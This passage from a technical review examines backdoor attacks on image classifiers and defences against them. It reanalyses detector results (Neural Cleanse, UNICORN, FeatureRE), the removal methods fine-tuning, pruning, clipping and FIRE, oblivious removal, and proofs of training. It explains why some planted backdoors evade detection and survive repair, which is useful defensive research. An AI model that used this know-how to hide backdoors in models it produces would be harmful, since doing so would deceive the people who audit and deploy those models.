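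Only the small convolutional network contains a multi-stage backdoor, so this table counts its flagged models separately:

| Detector | Small convolutional network: backdoored | Small convolutional network: reference | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer: backdoored | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer: reference | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 23 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 0.14 |
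| FeatureRE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 26 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored models and 31 reference models, so it could not tell them apart. Its average advantage is still 0.14 because the measure uses the absolute value of the gap. In four of the nine settings, it flagged more reference models than backdoored ones, and these failures count towards the average as if they were successes.

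Chance alone can produce a gap between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored and clean models. Suppose a detector flags each model with a probability of 30%, whether or not it has a backdoor. In a test on ten models of each kind, the expected number of flags is three for each group, but the actual numbers usually differ. The standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.05 models, and the average absolute difference is about 1.6 models. Dividing by ten gives an average advantage of about 0.16, measured as the absolute difference between the two rates.

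Choudhary and colleagues compare their results with a random-guessing value of zero, which would be correct only with an unlimited number of models. The correct value depends on how often each detector flags models. For Neural Cleanse, its flagging rates in the nine settings imply a chance level of about 0.16, slightly above the reported result of 0.14. For UNICORN, the rates imply a chance level of about 0.11, about half the reported 0.21.

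UNICORN probably detects backdoors better than chance. Its advantage reached 0.50 in two settings. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, it flagged nine backdoored models and four reference models. For the Vision Transformer on traffic signs, it flagged five backdoored models and no reference models. Over all nine settings, it flagged 28 backdoored and 15 reference models, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is only moderate evidence because UNICORN had the best result of three detectors. It is still a poor detector for practical use. For the Vision Transformer on house numbers, it flagged more reference models (seven) than backdoored ones (five).

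Nearly all of UNICORN's success came from the networks with a single edited layer. On the 60 models used to test the multi-stage backdoor, none of the three detectors did noticeably better than chance.

FeatureRE's average of 0.01 seems to come instead from a badly set threshold, because it flagged nearly all the small convolutional networks and none of the other architectures. FeatureRE should be fairly well suited to detecting this attack, which moves the features along a carrier that clean images are meant to contain little of. A separate threshold for each architecture might have given a more informative result.

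Choudhary and colleagues do not report running the same detectors on an ordinary backdoor, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to their attack. These detectors often miss backdoors that were not designed to be undetectable. In tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues, who did tune the thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture, Neural Cleanse caught 47% of a broad mix of backdoors and flagged 15% of clean models. FeatureRE caught 44% and flagged 12%.

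The experiment also provides little evidence about the theorem on sparse PCA, which concerns hidden structure in the weights. All three detectors search for a trigger by running images through the model, so they could fail because the trigger covers the whole image, even if the edited weights were easy to recognise. A test with a detector designed for this attack would have been worthwhile. Choudhary and colleagues argue that they don't need one because the theorem covers every efficient detector, but the theorem's guarantee does not hold at the settings they used.

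### Results for the attack by Eggen and colleagues

Eggen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 of their combinations of model, source class and target class. They ran it with default settings on ten random seeds and counted the backdoor as detected only if at least half of the runs identified the right target class. Four successful runs out of ten would count as a miss, although a defender might find that rate useful. They don't report how many runs succeeded or how often the method raises false alarms on clean models.

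The result is expected for a backdoor that needs to work for only one source class. The planted change also amplifies a direction that the clean network already uses, so the target class may not stand out as unusually easy to reach.

Eggen and colleagues also tried SmoothInv, a 2023 trigger inversion method that starts from a single image. It searches for a change to the image that makes the model predict a given class, and averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the image to make the search more stable. The researchers gave the defender a considerable advantage by using only images from the correct source class. Without that knowledge, a defender would have to try every pair of classes.

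SmoothInv found changes that led to the true target class, but it often found equally effective changes that led to other classes, so it did not reliably show which class was the target. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it did find effective triggers. But ordinary networks are also vulnerable to such changes, and a large enough change can lead to almost any class.

### Comparing the model with an original copy

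When the attacker started from a public model, the defender may be able to obtain the original. If the uploader claims that the copy is unchanged, the defender can test this by comparing checksums, because any edit to the weights changes the checksum. This works without a backdoor detector, however well the attacker hid the signal.

A copy with declared changes takes more work to check. The defender can subtract the original weights from the copy's weights and examine the differences. In the attack by Cao and colleagues, the differences would be limited to one neuron per layer and its connections. In the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, they would all be in the classification head, and the encoder would be unchanged.

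The previous section showed that, at the reported settings, the sum of squares of those changes reveals the backdoor if the defender knows the noise level. Ordinary PCA doesn't require that knowledge. On the ten-class datasets, the differences for ResNet-18 form ten lists of 512 numbers, one for each class. With noise alone, no direction would stand out much. With the weakest signal that Choudhary and colleagues report for this network, the strongest direction would typically be about 12 times as prominent as the next.

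The direction found by PCA would match the carrier to within about five degrees. The defender could then measure how much of the carrier the attacker added to each class. The target class received the largest positive amount, but PCA doesn't determine which way the carrier points, so the target could be the class with either the highest or the lowest value. The defender could then search for a pattern that moves the features along the carrier, trying both directions, and confirm the backdoor by activating it.

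Choudhary and colleagues do not report comparing an uploaded model with the original, and neither do the papers on HTell and DFBScanner. The comparison would be harder if the uploader had also retrained the whole model, because the planted changes would then be mixed with legitimate ones. A detailed description of the declared changes would help, since the defender could repeat them on the original and compare the result with the uploaded model.

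In the attack by Eggen and colleagues, the attacker trains the model and keeps the only clean version, so the defender has no original to compare it with. A large company or repository could train its own clean models, but two clean training runs produce different weights, so the defender would be comparing distributions of models rather than checking one model against its original.

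## Removing a backdoor, with or without finding it

A defender can try to break the path a backdoor's signal takes through the layers without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor. Retraining, pruning or otherwise disturbing the weights may destroy planted connections, and in a clean model it only reduces accuracy somewhat. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on this approach because they consider detection fundamentally limited. The result is hard to check, since a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate before or after the repair.

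### How each method breaks the route

In the toy network from earlier sections, neuron 3 carries the signal to class B. This is what some common treatments do to the edited network:

| Treatment | Clean image: logits of A and B | With the trigger: logits of A and B | Answer with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1.3 | 2 and 4.3 | B |
| Fine-tuning lowers neuron 3's weight on feature 1 to zero | 2 and 1 | 2 and 4 | B |
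| Pruning removes neuron 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | A |
| Clipping limits every weight to 1 | 2 and 1.2 | 2 and 2.6 | B |

Fine-tuning continues training on clean, correctly labelled images. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Features 3 and 4 are zero on the toy network's clean image, so neuron 3's planted weights on them stay at 1.41 however long training lasts. The table row shows one possible outcome, in which training removes the small error that neuron 3 causes on the clean image and then stops changing the neuron.

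Eggen and colleagues write that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor given enough time, because it converges to retraining. The toy network is a counterexample, unless fine-tuning uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In real networks, clean images usually activate the carrier a little, so fine-tuning does weaken the backdoor, though perhaps slowly.

Pruning deletes whole neurons or filters. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, deletes those least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest to recover accuracy. It works on the toy network because neuron 3 outputs only 0.2 on the clean image. Later methods choose neurons differently. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, describe one that deletes the neurons most sensitive to harmful weight changes and another that deletes those most sensitive to the input. Their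 own method looks for filters whose weights are larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would explain.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose when they removed each filter from backdoored ResNet-18 models. Removing some filters raised the loss on both clean and triggered images, so the models used those filters both to classify clean images and to carry out the backdoor, and pruning them lowers accuracy on clean images.

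That overlap is a serious problem for pruning when the carrier is a direction shared by many neurons. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues on ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer edits only the class output neurons, so pruning an edited neuron would remove a class. Pruning has a better chance against their attack on a small convolutional network for traffic signs, where clean images rarely activate most of the 39 edited hidden neurons. They report no pruning test.

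Clipping forces every weight into a fixed range, on the assumption that planted weights are unusually large. In the toy network, no limit removes the backdoor, because a limit low enough to weaken the planted weights also weakens class A's weights. With a limit below 0.2, the network assigns even the clean image to class B.

Added noise has a similar drawback. B leads A by 2.3 on the triggered image, but A leads B by only 0.7 on the clean image. Increasing the noise would therefore probably make the clean answer wrong before it broke the backdoor.

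### Fine-tuning the attack by Choudhary and colleagues

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the fully connected layers of their backdoored models for 20 epochs (passes over the data). They used about 500 clean images for CIFAR-10, 730 for the house numbers and 390 for the traffic signs, or 1% of the size of each training set. The last column gives the trigger's success on the clean model, which is the level that a complete removal should reach:

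| Dataset | Network | Before fine-tuning | After 20 epochs | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 99.5% | above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6% | above 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
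| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor in two of the nine cases and did almost nothing in three. The Vision Transformer kept at least two-thirds of its original attack success rate on every dataset. Its clean images contain the least of the carrier, so fine-tuning should change its planted weights slowly. The attack had also barely reduced its accuracy, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and neither explains the results for the small convolutional network, where fine-tuning left the backdoor intact on CIFAR-10 but removed it on the traffic signs.

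This was a light treatment, since twenty passes over 1% of the data amount to a fifth of one pass over the full training set. The defender also did not change the feature encoder, so the classification head still received the same signal from the trigger.

A more drastic repair is to discard the head and train a new one on the same clean images. For ResNet-18 on ten classes, the new head is one layer of 5,120 weights. The attack edits only the head, so replacing it would remove every planted weight, and the trigger should then work about as well as it does on a clean model. The same applies to the attack by Eggen and colleagues, whose changes all end up in the output layer. Neither paper reports this test. Retraining the head on so few images would lower accuracy somewhat, and it would not remove a backdoor that begins in the encoder.

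### Why recovered accuracy is no proof of removal

Fine-tuning restored clean accuracy long before it removed the backdoor, if it removed it at all. One epoch raised the small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original level, but the attack success rate stayed above 99% through all 20 epochs. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.9% in the first epoch, and the backdoor eventually disappeared. A defender who measured only accuracy would have seen a similar recovery in both networks.

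In the toy network, clean accuracy depends on what neuron 3 outputs on clean images, and the backdoor depends on what it outputs when the trigger is present, so fine-tuning can correct the clean output without changing the triggered one.

Fine-pruning can also leave a backdoor working without lowering accuracy. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, applied it to a traffic-sign classifier with a BadNets backdoor. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.3%, but the trigger still worked on every image.

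### Rereading the results of Eggen and colleagues

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried neutralises their backdoor without making the model unusable. They judge this by the attack success rate after each treatment. But their triggers often fool clean models too, so the rate after a perfect repair would be the clean model's rate rather than zero. These are six of their 16 cases and the average of all 16:

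| Network | Source → target | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| Vision Transformer | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
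| Vision Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer | Automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Average of 16 | | 53% | 93% | 88% | 82% | 83% |

For erythroblasts (immature red blood cells), clipping may remove all or nearly all of the planted effect. The attack's success rate after clipping is 54%, compared with 49% for the clean model, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. For lymphocytes to debris, the rate after clipping is 35%, compared with 27% for the clean model, so a small effect probably remains.

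Eggen and colleagues stopped each treatment once it had lowered accuracy by 5%, and by that criterion all of these models remained usable after repair. Clipping lowered overall accuracy from 97% to 96% in the erythroblast case and from 87% to 84% in the debris case. Pruning the Vision Transformer in the lymphocyte-to-monocyte case removed about three-quarters of the planted effect and lowered accuracy from 99% to 95%.

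Overall, the backdoor still worked well. In 11 of the 16 cases, the edit had added at least 26 percentage points to the trigger's success rate. The best of the three treatments removed roughly three-quarters or more of that gain in three of these cases, but at most about a third in the other eight. In the remaining five cases, the edit had added 11 points or less, so a high success rate after treatment is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

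A defender would also have to choose a defence without knowing which one would work. Clipping nearly removed the debris backdoor, while pruning raised its success rate from 88% to 99%. Eggen and colleagues expected the attack to resist removal because the planted change lies along a direction that the model's normal performance depends on. Most of their results fit that expectation, but the claim that no defence neutralises the attack is too strong.

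(The clean model is itself an imperfect baseline. Clipping may change how even a clean network responds to the trigger, so the best comparison would be a clean model after the same treatment.)

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor slowly because clean images rarely activate the carrier. Iwahana and colleagues address this with a three-step method that estimates how the trigger shifts the features entering the last layer and trains the model to resist that shift.

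First, for every class *k*, the defender computes the smallest single shift *s* that would send all the clean reference images to that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class *j* and every image *i*.

Here x̂ᵢ denotes the features of image *i*, and w_k the last layer's weights for class *k*. Each constraint requires class *k* to score at least as high as another class. For each of these other classes, only the image that makes the constraint hardest to satisfy matters, so a problem with ten classes has nine constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

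The defender then compares the lengths of the shifts and, much as in Neural Cleanse, treats a class whose shift is unusually short as the suspected target. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model to label clean features correctly both with and without the suspected target's shift added.

In the toy network, the smallest shift that takes the clean image's activations from A to B is about (−0.16, 0.16, 0.25), with a length of 0.34. Before the attacker's edits, the length was 0.71. The largest entry is for neuron 3, the only neuron the real trigger changes. The shift also changes the other two neurons, so it only approximates the trigger's effect. Training on the shifted activations still activates neuron 3, which the clean image hardly does.

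The defender needs the model's parameters and clean labelled images. Iwahana and colleagues used 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned for 50 epochs. They tested six attacks that work through poisoning or control of training:

| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Average attack success, before → after | Average clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success after fine-pruning |
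|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% → 2.4% | 93.7% → 92.2% | 19.6% |
| Traffic signs | 99.0% → 2.4% | 94.2% → 93.9% | 65.4% |

The new method's worst result on CIFAR-10 was against BadNets, which kept an attack success rate of 10.9%. The paper's figures don't support its claim of a substantial lead over rival defences on the traffic signs. SAU, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning, averaged 98.6% there on a score that combines suppression of the attack with preserved accuracy, against 98.0% for the new method. FT-SAM, another form of fine-tuning, was slightly ahead of the new method on CIFAR-10. The new method came first with the larger ResNet-50, and it was more consistent than FT-SAM, which left an average attack success rate of 34% on the traffic signs.

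Identifying the target class depends on a threshold that varies between datasets. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, Iwahana and colleagues flagged a class if its shift was more than 2 standard deviations shorter than average, but for TinyImageNet they required 3.5. The clean TinyImageNet model had a class at 2.45, which the lower threshold would have flagged. The method also assumes a single target class, and they leave backdoors with several targets to future work.

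None of the six attacks edits a finished model's weights the way a multi-stage backdoor does. The repair might work against the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, which relies on a strong response to one direction. It seems less likely to work against the single-source backdoors of Eggen and colleagues, because the computed shift has to move images of every class to the target.

### Correcting the activations while the model runs

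If the trigger always shifts a layer's activations in about the same direction, a defender can subtract that shift and run the remaining layers as usual. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence based on this idea. The defence doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor stays in the model and each triggered input needs its own correction.

In the toy network, the trigger changes the hidden activations from (2, 1, 0.2) to (2, 1, 2.2). Subtracting (0, 0, 2) restores the clean values and the answer A. The defender does not know this vector in advance and has to estimate it:

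1. Before deployment, the defender runs about 100 clean images through the model and records the average activations at several layers.
2. A separate detector flags suspicious inputs as they arrive.
3. For each flagged input, FIRE also runs a blurred and recoloured copy, on the assumption that distortion weakens the trigger's features more than the real content.
4. It averages two estimates of the trigger's direction: flagged inputs minus clean images, and flagged inputs minus their distorted copies.
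5. It subtracts the result at the earliest layer first and moves to later layers until the model's answer changes.

The estimate improves with every flagged input. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-type network, the corrected model correctly labeled an average of 22% of triggered images when they were the first to arrive and 73% when they were the tenth. By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP, which cleans the picture with an image-generating model, in all 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds.

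The best layer for the correction depends on the attack. With 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, Ahlers and colleagues could measure the direction accurately and try each layer. The correction worked early in the network for simple patches, from the middle onwards for WaNet's warping, and only near the end for one input-specific trigger. In ten of the 21 combinations, though the paper says more than half, the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The largest gap was 13 points.

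Ahlers and colleagues use the example of a car that cannot ignore a traffic sign just because it has a sticker on it. FIRE's slow start is a problem in this case because the first triggered sign may cause an accident. Simply shrinking the image and padding the edges took about 3 milliseconds and gave the right answer on an average of 59% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, far better than FIRE on its first image.

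FIRE also depends on the detector's accuracy. When a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean, the success rate on the tenth image fell by about 4 percentage points. That figure covers only triggered images. FIRE can also turn a right answer into a wrong one on a clean image flagged by mistake, because it keeps correcting until the answer changes.

### Removal without detection

The methods so far either guess where the backdoor is or disturb the weights with no guarantee of removing it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it, even one that no efficient detector could find. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

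One technique for removing a backdoor without finding it comes from research in the 1980s on random self-reducibility. A problem has this property if the answer to any particular question can be computed from the answers to randomly chosen questions. An attacker can spoil the answer to one question, but spoiling the answers to most random questions would ruin the model's accuracy.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by some fixed number, say 1,000. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and suppose that 370 + 450 is one of them. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number such as 680 and asks three other questions:

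- 370 + 680 = 1,050, which leaves 50
- 450 − 680 = −230, which leaves 770
- 50 + 770 = 820, the correct answer

The random number cancels out. Only two of the 1,000 possible choices (0 and 450) would reproduce the original question. All three answers are correct at least 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1%. The user never finds out which inputs are faulty, or whether any are.

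For machine learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues define success as producing essentially the same predictions whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Their methods need only the model's outputs and make no assumption about how an attacker might have altered it beyond what the defender can check, such as its average accuracy. The assumptions concern the true labels, which must come close to one of these forms:

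- A linear function of the inputs, or a polynomial. The defender can then correct the prediction for one input at a time.
- A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, roughly one that a few strongly weighted patterns describe. Examples are shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The defender can then build a whole clean model.

The method must also cost less than training a new model, or there would be no point in using the suspect one.

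Image classification does not obviously meet these conditions. If labels were close to a linear function of the pixels, nobody would need a deep network to predict them. No one knows a rule for working out the class of one photograph from the classes of random other photographs, as one can work out a sum from other sums using arithmetic. The questions also have to resemble ordinary inputs, because the model's accuracy on those does not guarantee accuracy on other inputs. Adding or subtracting two photographs does not usually give a plausible third.

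Moving from pixels to features does not solve the problem, because the backdoor, like the labels, is much closer to linear there. In the ResNet-18 attack by Choudhary and colleagues, the edited head is a linear function, so splitting a triggered image's features into two random parts and adding the two parts' logits gives exactly the same wrong answer. Accuracy on clean images does not rule out such a head, because clean features vary too little along the carrier to expose it.

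A simpler idea, called randomised smoothing, is to average the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This works against some adversarial examples, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it offers no guarantee against backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Their own method queries the model across the entire range of ordinary inputs, where an attacker could not corrupt as large a share of the answers without noticeably lowering accuracy.

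### Proof of honest training

A buyer could ask the trainer to prove that the weights came from the agreed training procedure, instead of repairing the finished model. An attacker who edited the weights after training, as in the attacks by Choudhary et al. and Eggen et al., could not supply a valid proof.

In the simplest form of proof, the trainer gives an auditor the data, the code, the starting weights and the random numbers, and the auditor runs the training again. This takes about as much computation as the original training and requires the trainer to reveal everything. It is practical for small models like those of Eggen and colleagues, who trained for only five epochs from publicly available weights. But different hardware rounds numbers differently, so even an honest trainer's result may not be reproduced exactly, and the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

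Cryptographic proofs avoid the repetition and can keep the data and weights secret, but they require a lot of computation from the trainer. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters. One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 such steps, so proving one pass would take about a month, and proving 100 would take nearly nine years. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second. Newer systems may be faster, but at the 2024 speed, proving a full training run was impractical even for a small image classifier.

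A valid proof that the trainer followed the procedure on particular data would still leave some attacks open, because the data may be poisoned. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the 2022 white-box constructions by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues would pass.
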